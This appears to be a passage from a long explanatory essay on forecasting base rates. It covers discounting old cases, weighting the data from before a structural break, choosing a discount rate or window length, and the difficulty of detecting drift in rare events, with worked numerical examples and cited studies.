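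Exact updating in this model reacts more strongly to surprises than exponential forgetting does. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the rate was 10% last year and thinks there is a 5% chance that it jumped this year, to a value that could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the event occurs, the probability of a jump rises from 5% to 21%, and the estimated rate rises to 22%. If the event occurs again the next year, the probability that the rate has changed rises to 68%, and the estimate rises to 53%. Exponential forgetting with λ = 0.9 would raise the estimate from 10% to 19% and then to 27%.

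A model of a moving rate takes more computation, though. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* explains that an ideal observer has to treat each past observation as a possible change point and keep a probability for every possibility. The review also describes a simplified model that checks only for a change at the latest observation.

Often even that is unnecessary. Yu and Cohen show that if new rates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the exact update is close to

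next estimate ≈ ½(1−α) + ⅓α × observation + ⅔α × current estimate

The thirds come from Laplace's rule, which adds two imaginary cases to the one real case. Applying the formula repeatedly gives exponential forgetting, with a decay of about ⅔α per observation. The constant term keeps pulling the estimate towards 50%, the average of the distribution that new rates are drawn from.

The approximation works when jumps are frequent, because the forecaster never becomes sure enough of the rate for a surprise to be strong evidence of a jump. Ryali, Reddy and Yu (2018) argue more generally in *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* that when each observation carries little information, detecting changes is difficult and also unnecessary for good predictions. They credit much of the filter's accuracy to the constant pull of the prior, which a plain running average lacks. However, Yu and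 Cohen find that the approximation gets worse as α approaches 1, meaning that jumps become rare. Many base rates jump that rarely. If a rate jumps once in fifty years, the two-thirds rule implies a half-life of less than two years, which discards most of the useful record.

### People who see change in stable sequences

Yu and Cohen developed the model to explain an odd finding about reaction times. In a 2002 experiment by Cho and colleagues, people pressed a button to say whether a letter "o" on a screen was small or large. The order was random, so earlier letters did not help predict the next one. People still responded fastest when a letter continued a run of repetitions or alternations, and slowest when it broke one.

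Someone who believed in a fixed rate of repetition would show this effect at first but lose it as evidence built up. In simulations matched to the experiment, with 840 trials in the first half and 720 in the second, the fixed-rate model predicted a much weaker effect in the second half. The Dynamic Belief Model predicted that the effect would persist, as it did in people.

Yu and Cohen also estimated how much each earlier trial influenced the six participants. With each new trial, the influence of an earlier one fell to about 0.57 of its previous value, a half-life of just over one trial. Their numerical fit translates this into an α of 0.77, as if people expected the rate of repetition to change about every four trials. The two-thirds rule alone would give 0.86, or a change about every seven trials. They argue that truly random sequences are rare outside laboratories, so expecting change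 usually helps.

Ryali, Reddy and Yu report that the exponential filter also reproduces people's behaviour in a visual search task about as well as the full Dynamic Belief Model does. This doesn't establish which computation people perform. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper, a reviewer objected that the two can't be distinguished using the behavioural data, and noted that the authors conceded the point.

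Telling people that a rate is stable may not stop them from overreacting to recent cases. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*, participants had either a true or a false belief about whether the odds in a task would reverse. Those with the true belief learned faster when the odds did reverse, but when the odds were stable, expecting stability made no significant difference to how fast people updated. These are quick decisions in small experiments, and a forecaster with a spreadsheet may do better. Still, the results are a reason to distrust the feeling that the latest few cases show a new pattern, and to write down an assumed drift before looking at those cases.

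### Forecasting further ahead

The local-level model forecasts the same rate as a discounted average for every future date, but it also estimates the error, which grows the further ahead the date is. The error variance k periods ahead is K + kq, in units of the noise variance. For a rate near 10% that drifts by one point a year, the typical error is 5.4 percentage points now, 6.3 points for the rate in ten years and 8.9 points for the rate in fifty. If the drift is two points a year, the typical error grows from 7.6 points now to 16 points for the rate in fifty years.

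Uncertainty about the rate doesn't affect the chance of a single event, which depends only on the average of the possible rates, but it does matter over longer stretches. If the rate is known to be 10% a year, the chance of ten years without the event is 35%. If 10% is the forecaster's best guess, with a typical error of six percentage points, the chance is about 41%, because a long quiet spell would be unsurprising if the rate were 4%.

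A model can also let the rate return to a long-run level. Each period, the rate closes a fixed fraction of the gap to that level and then takes its random step. Distant forecasts then move towards the long-run level, as they do in Donker van Heel and Shephard's method, and the uncertainty levels off instead of growing forever. The Dynamic Belief Model has the same tendency, since each jump draws a new rate from the same fixed distribution.

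Each addition needs more assumptions. The local-level model requires only q. Return to a mean requires a long-run rate and a speed of return, and a moving trend requires a slope and a variance for the slope's drift. Ten events in forty years are too few to estimate all of these, so the results depend largely on the forecaster's prior opinions. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* describes a model that learns its forgetting factor, but only by assuming that the longer things have been stable, the less likely they are to change. That assumption may be sensible for an animal learning a task, but is much less obviously sensible for a financial system or an ageing bridge.

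### Why averages lag behind a trend

If a rate moves steadily in one direction, any average of past cases will lag behind it, whatever the weights. Suppose the rate falls by c each year. The rate k years ago was ck higher than it is now, so on average the estimate is too high by c times the weighted average age of the cases. The forecaster could remove the lag only by putting all the weight on the newest case, and then the estimate would be almost pure noise.

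With λ = 0.9 the average age is nine years, and forecasting next year's rate adds another, so if the rate falls by c a year, the forecast is too high by 10c. The error settles there because the estimate moves each year by only K times the latest error. The error grows until K × error = c, when the estimate falls as fast as the rate, and then stays at c/K. For the ordinary average, the average age rises as the record grows, so the lag gets worse every year, as it did for the all-years average of airline deaths.

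When the rate changes by a constant percentage each year, the lag can be very large. The airline death rate, for example, fell by 7.5% a year. After fifty years of such a decline, an exponentially weighted average of the yearly rates is 2.8 times the final year's rate with λ = 0.9 and 1.5 times with λ = 0.8. Even with λ = 0.5, a half-life of one year, it is 9% too high. If λ is above 0.925, the old rates grow faster with age than their weights shrink, so the estimate's error grows without limit as the record gets longer.

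A string of errors in the same direction therefore suggests that the model needs a trend. The usual extension keeps a second running estimate, of the yearly change, and adds it to the level before each new observation. Charles Holt developed a smoothing method of this kind in the 1950s. Actuaries often remove the trend beforehand. Boor's formulas are meant for old claims already adjusted to the current price level, so the weights only have to account for the remaining drift.

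A trend in a base rate is better modeled in the log-odds or the logarithm of the rate, since a straight line through the rate itself eventually crosses zero. Fernandes models trends this way and keeps the slope constant, arguing that counts and yes-or-no data rarely contain enough information to detect changes in the slope.

An error in the slope also distorts longer forecasts more. If the true decline were 5.5% a year and the forecaster used 7.5%, the forecast would be about 19% too low after ten years and 66% too low after fifty. Leaving the trend out causes a known kind of error, but extrapolating it for fifty years assumes that the slope will stay the same for as long as the entire airline record.

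## Should cases from before a sudden break be dropped?

Dropping all the cases from before a sudden break in a rate can be a mistake, even when the forecaster is certain that the break happened. Unless the break is large, the old cases can reduce the variance of the estimate by enough to outweigh the bias they add. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) prove this for regression models in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, but it is easier to derive for a simple frequency.

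### The best weight on the old average

Suppose a forecaster has one average from the cases since the break, with variance a, and another from the cases before it, with variance b. The true rate changed by δ at the break. If the old average gets weight w and the new one gets 1−w, the variance of the combined estimate is (1−w)²a + w²b and its bias is wδ. Therefore

expected squared error = (1−w)²a + w²(b + δ²)

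The break acts like extra noise in the old average, raising its variance from b to b + δ². The error is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when (1−w)a = w(b + δ²), so

w = a/(a + b + δ²)

The best weight on the old average, w, is never exactly zero, however large the break. Using this weight gives an expected squared error of a(1−w), where a is the expected squared error from the new cases alone. Including the old cases therefore reduces the error by a fraction w. If w is 3%, the forecaster loses almost nothing by dropping them.

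For example, suppose an event's true rate was 20% a year for 40 years and has been 10% for the 10 years since. The variance of a single year's outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 before the break and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after it. This gives a = 0.09/10 = 0.009, b = 0.16/40 = 0.004 and δ² = 0.01, so the best weight on the old average is 39%. The table compares the expected squared errors and repeats the calculation for shorter and longer records since the break.

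| Years since the break | New years only | All years equally | Best weight | Weight on the old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0180 | 0.0113 | 0.0079 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.0090 | 0.0093 | 0.0055 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0067 | 0.0034 | 24% |
| 40 | 0.0023 | 0.0041 | 0.0019 | 14% |

With 10 new years, dropping the old record gives a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, and pooling everything gives 9.7. The best weight, which counts each old year about a sixth as much as a new one, reduces the typical error to 7.4 points, even though it biases the estimate upwards by 3.9 points. With 20 new years, pooling is clearly worse than dropping, and the best weight removes only a quarter of the error.

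Pesaran and Timmermann find that a forecaster should keep a larger share of old data when the break is small, when few observations have come since, and when the variance rose at the break. The last condition matters for base rates because the variance of a yes-or-no event is highest when its rate is near 50%. An old record is therefore more useful when a rare event has become more common than when it has become rarer. If the rate had risen from 10% to 20% instead of falling, the best weight on the old average would be 57%, and the expected squared error would drop from 0.0160 to 0.0069.

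Pesaran and Timmermann choose a window, so each observation counts fully or not at all. In the example, the best window keeps only 5 of the 40 old years and lowers the error from 0.0090 to 0.0087. Nearly all the benefit comes from giving the old years partial weight. Exponential forgetting gives partial weights, but they don't suit a single break, because it gives the year just before the break more weight than the first year of the record, even though it is no better a guide.

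If one break raised the rate and a later one returned it to its old level, the oldest cases may be better evidence than those in between. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, also find that old data can sometimes reduce bias in models that predict a series from its own past values. The coefficients of these models tend to be biased in small samples even without a break.

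### The size of the break is hard to estimate

The formula requires δ, which the forecaster doesn't know but can estimate from the gap between the old and new averages. In the example, the standard error of that gap is √(a+b), or 11.4 percentage points, which is larger than the break itself. About a quarter of the time, the event would occur at least twice in the 10 new years by luck, making the new average 20% or higher, and the forecaster might see no fall at all.

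Even so, using the observed gap works fairly well here. When the break date and both variances are given, its expected squared error is about 0.0067, which is higher than the ideal 0.0055 but lower than the error from dropping the old years.

Using the observed gap works less well after a larger break. If the old rate had been 40%, the error would be about 0.010, compared with 0.009 for the new years alone. If the event happens to occur in three of the new years, the new average is 30%, which is already far too high. Because that is only 10 points below the old average, the method gives the old average a weight of 36% and raises the estimate further.

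In simulations of a model with several coefficients, Pesaran and Timmermann estimated the date and size of the break and used them to balance bias against variance. The forecasts were generally slightly worse than those from the post-break data alone. In one set of simulations, a fairly small break came after 75 of 100 observations. When the true date was known, dropping the old data reduced the squared forecast error by 25% relative to using the full record, and the balancing method reduced it by 23%. Having to estimate the date lowered both reductions by 11 percentage points, to 14% and 12%. Averaging forecasts over many windows, which doesn't require estimating a date, reduced the error by 21%.

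These results don't show that old data are useless after small breaks. In every simulation where the coefficients changed, the break was large enough that using only the new data worked better than using the full record when the true break date was known, so the old data had little to add.

A rough guess at the size of the break, δ, may be safer than the observed gap if it comes from outside the record, such as from how much similar changes moved the rate elsewhere. In the example, guessing 5 points instead of 10 would give an error of 0.0063, and guessing 20 would give 0.0066. Both are at least as good as using the observed gap. A forecaster who is unsure of the size should average the possible values of δ². For example, an even chance of no break or a 20-point break gives an average δ² of 0.02 and a weight of 27% on the old average.

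### Does the break matter for the forecast?

Economists' standard tests for structural breaks check whether the data are compatible with no change at all, but a real break may still be too small to justify dropping the old cases. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) presents a test for whether a break is large enough. The test starts from the assumption that the break is just large enough for the new data alone to forecast as well as the full record.

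If the forecaster knows the date of the break and single cases are equally noisy before and after it, dropping the old cases beats pooling everything only when the break is larger than the standard error of the observed gap (δ² > a + b). In the 10-and-40-year example, the old years are noisier, so the threshold is 9.7 points instead of 11.4. This is why dropping and pooling nearly tie for a break of 10 points.

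Not knowing the date raises the threshold. Boot and Pick find that it is about 3 standard errors for a break 15% of the way through the record and about 1.2 for one 85% of the way through. For a break after 80% of the record, as in the example, it is 1.3, or roughly 15 points. (Their figures are for large samples, so they are only a guide for 50 yes-or-no observations.)

One explanation for the difference between early and late breaks is that the search skips dates near either end of the record. It therefore tends to place an early break too late, which discards good data from after the break. It tends to place a late break too early, which keeps a few observations from before the break, and these may even help.

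Combining the old and new averages instead of dropping the old one helps only a little when the date of the break is uncertain. Boot and Pick's version gives the full-record forecast a weight of 1/(1+ζ), where ζ is δ²/(a+b) for a simple frequency. With equal variances, this equals the best weight derived above. The combined forecast nearly always beats using the new data alone, but for a break 80% of the way through the record, it beats the full-record forecast only if the break exceeds 1.15 standard errors. The break in the example is 0.88 standard errors, so if the forecaster had to estimate its date, pooling all 50 years would probably be better.

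The forecaster needs an observed gap well above these thresholds to conclude that dropping the old cases would help, because chance can also produce a gap. The table gives the gaps required at the usual 5% level, in standard errors.

| What the forecaster is testing | Break date fixed beforehand | Break date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rate changed at all | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Whether dropping the old data improves the forecast | 2.6 | 3.4 (late break) to 4.9 (early break) |

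Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly series on the American economy, in rolling windows of ten years. When they predicted each month from the one before, a standard test found a break in 22% of the windows, but by their own test only 10% had a break worth modelling. When they used the previous six months, the figures were 11% and 4%. Some labour-market series had breaks worth modelling in up to 70% of windows, while prices and the stock market had hardly any.

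They then used each test to decide whether to drop the pre-break data. Using their test instead of the standard one reduced the squared forecast error by 5% in the one-month model and 7% in the six-month model, averaged over cases where at least one test detected a break. This is evidence against reacting to every statistically significant break, but it doesn't show how either approach compares with always using the full window.

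The result is consistent with Stock and Watson's 1996 finding, recounted in *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), that breaks were widespread in American economic data but modelling them did little to improve forecasts. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), however, studied 60 economic series and found that breaks matter for forecasting in the vast majority of cases, though no single method of handling them is consistently best.

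### Break dates found by searching

The required gap between the rates before and after a break is larger when the date was chosen by searching the record, because anyone who tries many dates will find one where the two rates differ by chance. Even when the true rate is constant, the largest gap in a long record exceeds 2 standard errors roughly a third of the time.

The invented 40-year record used earlier shows its largest gap in event rates when it is split after year 19. The event occurred in eight of the first 19 years (42%) and in two of the next 21 (10%), a gap of 2.4 standard errors. If the forecaster had named year 19 in advance, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But if the forecaster picked year 19 because the gap is largest there, the relevant figure is the probability that chance would produce such a gap somewhere in the record, which is nearly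 one in five.

Searching for a break also exaggerates its size. If the forecaster assumes the 33-point gap is the true change, the old average gets a weight of only 3%, and the estimate for year 41 is 10.6%. If the true change was 10 points, the weight should be about 15% and the estimate 14.5%. A forecaster who searches for a break is therefore likely to give the old record too little weight, even if the rate did change.

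A date fixed by an outside event avoids this problem. For example, the date when each American state added the pregnancy checkbox doesn't depend on how many maternal deaths it recorded afterwards. An analyst can split each state's series at its own date and check whether the recorded rate jumps there. If states added the checkbox in different years and the rate jumped in each one after it did so, coincidence is unlikely to explain the pattern. The average jump in the other states also gives an estimate of δ for a state with little data.

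The forecaster has to choose the event without looking at the record, though. A forecaster who notices that British coal-mining disasters became rarer around 1890 and then looks for a cause will probably find a law, a union or an invention from about the right time. That explanation may be correct, but the date still came from searching the record. A law may also pass in one year, take effect in another and be properly enforced only from a third. Trying all three dates and keeping the one with the largest gap between the rates before and after is also a search, though a smaller one.

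New technologies are harder to date than laws because they usually spread over several years, as credit cards with RFID chips did. A forecaster can leave the transition years out of both averages or give them intermediate weights, but should decide which years these are before comparing the rates. Historical starting points, such as 1956 for AI research, call for the same caution. A forecaster can use an outside date to divide the record, but the date doesn't establish that the rate changed then or by how much.

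## How should the discount rate be chosen?

A formula converts the speed of a base rate's drift into a half-life for the discount, but forecasters rarely know how fast the rate is drifting. When events are frequent and the record is long, they can choose a discount rate by checking how well different values would have predicted past events. When events are rare, different discount rates fit the record almost equally well, so forecasters have to rely mostly on judgement.

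### Scoring past forecasts

The most direct method is to forecast the past under several discount factors and keep the one that did best. Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, worked with English matches from 1992 to 1995. Their model gives each team an attacking and a defensive strength, and a match from k half-weeks ago has weight e^(−ξk), so a larger ξ means faster forgetting. They chose ξ roughly like this:

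1. Pick a candidate value of ξ.
2. At each half-weekly date, fit the team strengths to all earlier matches, using the weights.
3. Use those strengths to give each of the next matches a probability of a home win, a draw and an away win.
4. Take the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, and add up these logarithms over all the matches.
5. Repeat for other values of ξ and keep the one with the highest total.

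The best value was 0.0065 per half-week, which *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) still uses. At this rate, a match's weight halves after ln 2/0.0065 ≈ 107 half-weeks, or about a year.

Treating ξ as one more parameter and maximising the weighted likelihood over it fails because the log-likelihood is a sum of negative numbers. Faster forgetting shrinks the weights on all of them, so the total rises even if the forecasts get worse. *On the dependence in football match outcomes* (2021) gives another reason, which is that Dixon and Coles's method has a different weighted likelihood at every date and no single one to maximise.

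Later football studies found other half-lives. For club matches, *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (2021) reports a best value of 390 days over ten Premier League seasons, close to Dixon and Coles's value. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019* (2019) uses 500 days for women's national teams, and *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) uses three years for men's. National teams play fewer matches a year than clubs, which probably explains some of the difference, since a longer half-life is needed when there are fewer cases per year.

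With this much data, a forecaster can let the discount vary over time. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli, 2025) uses each period's results to set how much to borrow from the period before, separately for attack and defence. For example, the model can discount the past more steeply for all teams after a busy transfer window than in a quieter period. The paper reports better forecasts than those from models with a constant speed of change, on five seasons from three leagues.

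Ten Premier League seasons contain 3,800 matches, but the invented 40-year record from earlier contains only ten events, so scoring forecasts on it is a much less decisive way to choose a discount rate. This table scores a forecast for each year from 11 to 40, made from the years before it.

| λ | Half-life in years | Total log score | Forecast for year 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | −17.06 | 9.7% |
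| 0.9 | 6.6 | −15.95 | 13.6% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | −15.96 | 18.2% |
| 1 (no discounting) | – | −16.35 | 25.0% |

The gap of 0.40 means that λ = 0.9 gave the actual sequence of events e^0.40, or about 1.5, times the probability that no discounting gave it. That is very weak evidence for discounting, even though eight of the ten events fell in the first half of the record. The values 0.9 and 0.95 fit almost equally well, but their forecasts for year 41 differ by almost five percentage points.

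Estimating the drift in a time-varying-parameter model by maximum likelihood amounts to the same kind of scoring. The likelihood of a record is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each case just before it occurred, so the drift with the highest likelihood also has the best one-step-ahead log score.

### Estimating each window's error

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, choose a rolling window by estimating how wrong each one is now, instead of how wrong it has been on average. Ideally, the forecaster would pick the window whose estimate is closest to the true current rate. Since that rate is unknown, they replace it with a rougher estimate that allows for a trend. For a simple base rate, their procedure works like this:

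1. Test whether the rate has changed at all. If the test finds no change, use the whole record.
2. Otherwise, take a fairly long pilot window, fit a straight line to the cases in it, and read off the line's value at the latest date.
3. Choose the shorter window whose plain average is closest to that value.

The line is a noisy estimate, but it has less bias than an average because it follows the trend up to the present. Inoue and colleagues prove that, in large samples, using the line works as well as knowing the true rate if the rate changes smoothly.

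They also show that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record. The chance error of an average over a window of R cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, while the bias grows in proportion to R/T if the rate follows a smooth path over the whole record. The two balance when R^(3/2) is proportional to T, so a record eight times as long needs a window four times as long. This assumes that the rate moves by the same total amount in a long record as in a short one, and so more slowly per period. If it drifts equally fast in both, the longer record does not justify a longer window.

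On the 40-year record, the procedure would probably stop at the first step. The largest gap between early and late rates was 2.4 standard errors, below the 3.0 required when searching over break dates, so the forecaster would use all 40 years and estimate 25%. If the forecaster skipped the test and fitted a line to all 40 years, the line would end at 3.8%. The windows with rates closest to that are one to four years long and contain no events, so the estimate would be zero. A line fitted to only the last 20 years would end at 12.9% and lead to an estimate of 12.5%. With so few events, the estimate depends almost entirely on the test and the pilot window.

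*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the method to forecasts that first condense a large set of economic series into a few common factors. The forecaster estimates both the factors and the coefficients from the same recent data, so the choice of window affects the forecast twice. The evidence that this version reduces forecast errors comes from simulations.

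### Averaging over windows

A forecaster can also avoid choosing a single discount rate. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, make the same forecast from many windows of different lengths and take the plain average. Recent cases still get more weight because they appear in more of the windows, including the short ones, where each case counts for more.

On the 40-year record, windows of 5 to 40 years, in steps of 5, give estimates between 10% and 25%, which average 17.1%. In that average, the newest year has 6.8% of the weight and each of the oldest five years has 0.3%. Averaging the four forecasts in the table of discount factors gives nearly the same result, 16.6%.

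Pesaran and Pick calculate how much averaging estimates across different window lengths increases the error when the level has not shifted. With 100 observations, averaging over windows of 10 or more observations raises the squared error from 0.010 for the full record to 0.017 (in units of the noise variance). If the level shifted ten observations ago by 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, averaging reduces the squared error from 0.140 to 0.105. For an event with a base rate near 10%, that shift is about 12 percentage points. Averaging starts to beat the full record at a shift of somewhere between 3 and 6 points.

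Exponential forgetting with a λ of 0.95 did better than averaging over windows after large breaks and worse after small ones, while a λ of 0.99 did the reverse. The choice of λ mattered more than anything else the forecaster had to set. Averaging over windows is seldom the best method for a particular break, but it avoids the large errors that come from a badly wrong λ.

Their results on real data were less impressive. For weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, averaging produced typical errors about 3% smaller than using only the data since the last detected break. It was less than 1% better than using the full history, and that difference was not statistically significant for any of the 20 series.

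Scoring and averaging can also be combined. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, give each candidate window a weight that falls exponentially with its past squared error, and then use the weighted average of the window lengths. They compared this with other methods on simulated series of 100 observations. The table shows the squared error of the resulting estimates, where 1 is the error of a plain average when the level is constant. (The two larger figures for the plain average come from their formula for large samples.)

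| Method | No drift | Slower drift | Faster drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all observations | 1 | 9.3 | 34 |
| Window with the best score on the last ten forecasts | 4.4 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Average of windows, weighted by that score | 1.7 | 6.1 | 15.5 |
| Inoue and colleagues' window | 3.1 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| λ with the best score on the last ten forecasts | 6.8 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| λ from maximum likelihood | 2.2 | 6.2 | 12.0 |

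For an event with a 10% base rate and one case a year, the slower drift corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points a year and the faster drift to 3 points. Both are quite fast. Even so, picking λ by its score on ten forecasts does no better than the plain average at the slower drift, and it is almost seven times worse when there is no drift. Maximum likelihood does much better, partly because it scores the whole record.

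Maximum likelihood also benefits here because its model of the drift is correct and the noise is independent from one period to the next. When Hirano and Wright correlated neighbouring errors, its squared error when there was no drift rose from 2.2 to 15, because a run of similar errors looks like a change in the level. Many base rates have this problem. For example, outbreaks and bankruptcies come in clusters, and a forecaster who treats each cluster as drift will discount older cases too heavily.

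Hirano and Wright also tried these methods on 210 American economic series. Compared with using the full history, picking the window with the best score made the typical error 1.7% larger on average, and the score-weighted window made it 0.5% smaller.

### Lengthening the window until old cases disagree

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start from the most recent case and work backwards. For a base rate, their algorithm is:

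1. Start with a window of r = 1 case.
2. Compare the average of the last r cases with the average of the last 2r.
3. If they differ by no more than a threshold, double r and repeat, as long as the record is long enough.
4. If they differ by more, stop and use the last r cases.

The threshold is four times S(r), a limit on how far luck is likely to move an average of r cases:

S(r) = [C₁ + C₂√(2 ln(π²/6δ)) + C₂√(2 ln(log₂ r + 10))] / √r

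Here δ is the probability of failure that the forecaster will accept. The constants C₁ and C₂ describe how quickly averages converge. For a yes-or-no event, standard bounds give C₁ = 1/2 and C₂ = 1/√2. The last term in the brackets accounts for checking several window lengths and grows extremely slowly.

The algorithm never estimates the drift. It only checks whether doubling the window would add more bias than it removes noise. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error is at most a constant multiple of

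the smallest value over r of (noise in an average of r cases + largest change in the rate within the last r cases)

up to a small extra term. The forecaster therefore does nearly as well, apart from the constant, as someone who knew the amount of drift in advance. If there is no drift, the algorithm keeps doubling and loses little compared with using the full record. The guarantee requires independent cases and known values of C₁ and C₂, but it doesn't require the drift to be smooth or random.

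The algorithm works poorly on short records because the proof allows the constant to exceed 20. With the values of C₁ and C₂ above, the threshold is so high that the algorithm can't stop until it compares the last 1,024 cases with the last 2,048. Before that, it wouldn't stop even if the event had gone from never happening to always happening. On the 40-year record, it would double its window to 32 years and then run out of data, which gives an estimate of 21.9%.

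A forecaster can lower the threshold but loses the guarantee by doing so. Suppose they double the window from 5 years to 10, 20 and 40, and stop when the older half differs from the newer half by more than two standard errors. The event happened in 10% of the last 20 years and 40% of the 20 before, a gap of 2.2 standard errors, so they would keep the 20-year window and estimate 10%. With a threshold of 2.5 standard errors, they would use all 40 years and estimate 25%.

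### How far ahead is the forecast?

The local-level model gives the same forecast for every future date, so the same λ is best for all of them. A forecaster who cares about the next decade can therefore tune λ on one-year-ahead forecasts. This doesn't hold if the rate tends to return to a usual level or follows a trend.

When a rate tends to return to its usual level, forecasts further ahead should give more weight to old cases. The latest cases show where the rate is now, but by the forecast date it will have moved part of the way back, and old cases are good evidence of the level it will move towards. Araneda (2021), in *Asset volatility forecasting*, found this pattern for the volatility of 22 large American stocks from 2000 to 2020. The best daily λ was 0.92 for forecasts of the next five trading days, 0.95 for ten and 0.98 for 21, which correspond to half-lives of 8, 14 and 34 trading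 days. The last half-life is imprecise because a λ of 0.97, with a half-life of 23 days, gave almost equally good forecasts.

A trend has the opposite effect if the forecaster leaves it out of the model, so more distant forecasts call for faster discounting. Suppose a rate near 10% is falling by half a percentage point a year, and one case arrives each year. The best λ is 0.90 for next year's forecast (a half-life of 6.6 years) and 0.87 for a forecast ten years ahead (about five years). The distant forecast will be too high anyway because the rate keeps falling, and each extra point of bias adds more to the squared error when the bias is already large. Reducing the lag is therefore worth some extra noise. Adding a trend to the model would be a better solution.

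Scoring past forecasts at the horizon that matters provides little evidence for choosing λ when that horizon is long. A 40-year record contains four separate decades, so a forecaster tuning λ for ten-year forecasts has at most three or four independent outcomes to score. Forecasts from successive years add less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because their ten-year periods overlap.

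When forecast periods overlap, information about the outcome can also leak into the forecast. Araneda reports that resetting λ every day, to the value that would have been best the day before, cut the squared error of 21-day forecasts by about a quarter. But the best λ for the 21 days ending yesterday depends on those days' outcomes, and 20 of those days are also in the period ending today. Someone making the forecast 21 days ago couldn't have known that λ. The improvement disappeared for one-day forecasts, which don't overlap, so it probably came from this leak.

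### Why three events can't settle it

All these methods need evidence about whether the rate has changed, and rare events provide very little. Suppose an event has happened three times, once in the first half of the record and twice in the second. A forecaster wants to compare a constant rate with one that doubled at the midpoint.

Each event had a 1/2 chance of falling in the second half if the rate was constant, and a 2/3 chance if the rate doubled. The probability of one early event followed by two late ones is therefore (1/2)³ = 1/8 under a constant rate and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 under a doubled one. This makes the sequence 32/27, or about 1.2, times as likely under the doubled rate, so a forecaster who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the doubling a probability of 54%.

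This split would support any other size of change even less, because the observed count doubled exactly. If 30 events split 10 and 20, the ratio is (32/27)^10, or about 5.5 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 takes about 41 events split in the same proportion. A longer record helps only if it contains more events, so three events in 300 years are no better evidence of a doubling than three in 30.

Estimating the drift directly is misleading because the estimate is often exactly zero. Suppose the base rate is near 10%, with one case a year for 40 years. Even if the rate never moves, chance alone produces a typical gap of 9.5 percentage points between the averages of the first and last 20 years. One way to estimate the drift is to square the observed gap and subtract the square of 9.5 points. When the gap is smaller than 9.5 points, the result is negative, but a variance can't be negative, so the estimate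 is set to zero.

With no drift, the estimated drift is zero in about 68% of records. If the rate drifts by one point a year, which would justify a half-life of 21 years, the estimate is still zero in about 65%. Even with ten cases a year, the figure would be 47%. An estimate of zero is therefore almost no evidence that the rate is constant. But it has a large effect on the forecast, because zero drift means an infinite half-life and so no discounting.

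Economists call it the pile-up problem when an estimate lands at the very end of its possible range. Stock and Watson examined it in 1998 for models with slowly moving coefficients. It affects maximum likelihood, and Hirano and Wright find that it also affects choosing an exponential discount by its past score. Averaging over the possible discounts, weighted by their scores, avoids the problem because an average over a range can't lie at its very end. With little data, though, the result depends mostly on which discounts the forecaster included and how plausible they seemed beforehand.

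### Stating a range of drift

Since the range matters so much, a forecaster of rare events should choose it deliberately. They can do this in three steps:

1. Write down a low, a middle and a high guess for how far the rate might typically move in 25 years.
2. Divide each by five to get the typical drift per year, and convert it to a half-life with the earlier formula.
3. Make a forecast with each half-life and average the forecasts.

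Suppose an event has happened three times in 60 years, and the forecaster thinks its rate might typically move by 1.25, 2.5 or 5 percentage points in 25 years. At a base rate of 5%, the noise has a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the half-lives are 60, 30 and 15 years respectively. The table gives the forecasts for year 61, both if the events were spread through the record and if they all came early.

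| Typical change in 25 years | Half-life | Events in years 14, 41 and 52 | Events in years 5, 12 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | 60 years | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 points | 30 years | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 points | 15 years | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Average forecast | – | 5.6% | 2.9% |

In the first record the discount hardly matters, and time spent refining it would be wasted. In the second, the highest forecast is 2.4 times the lowest, and the forecaster should report that range along with the average. (If the event had never happened, every half-life would give a forecast of zero, so the forecaster would need a prior as well.)

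Guesses about drift are better if they come from outside the record. One source is a related event with many more cases, where scoring past forecasts does work. For example, someone forecasting rare bridge collapses might look at how fast the rate of serious defects found by inspectors has changed. The best half-lives in the football studies ranged from about one year to three within a single sport, which suggests that a borrowed half-life is only a rough guide. A fourfold range like the one in the table is therefore not too wide.

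Equal weights are a reasonable start, and the forecaster can update them by multiplying each half-life's weight by the probability that its forecast gave to what happened. Most years without an event change the weights very little. In the second record, though, the 60-year half-life gives an event in year 61 a probability 2.4 times as high as the 15-year one does. If the event happened, the weights would become 46% for the 60-year half-life, 35% for the 30-year one and 19% for the 15-year one.

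## Has discounting old cases improved forecasts?

Discounting old cases has greatly improved forecasts in some fields and made no difference in others. The clearest evidence comes from baseball, where teams change quickly and play enough games each year for a single season to be informative. Gains elsewhere are harder to measure, partly because researchers often compare discounting methods only with each other and not with a forecast that doesn't discount.

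### Sixty years of baseball

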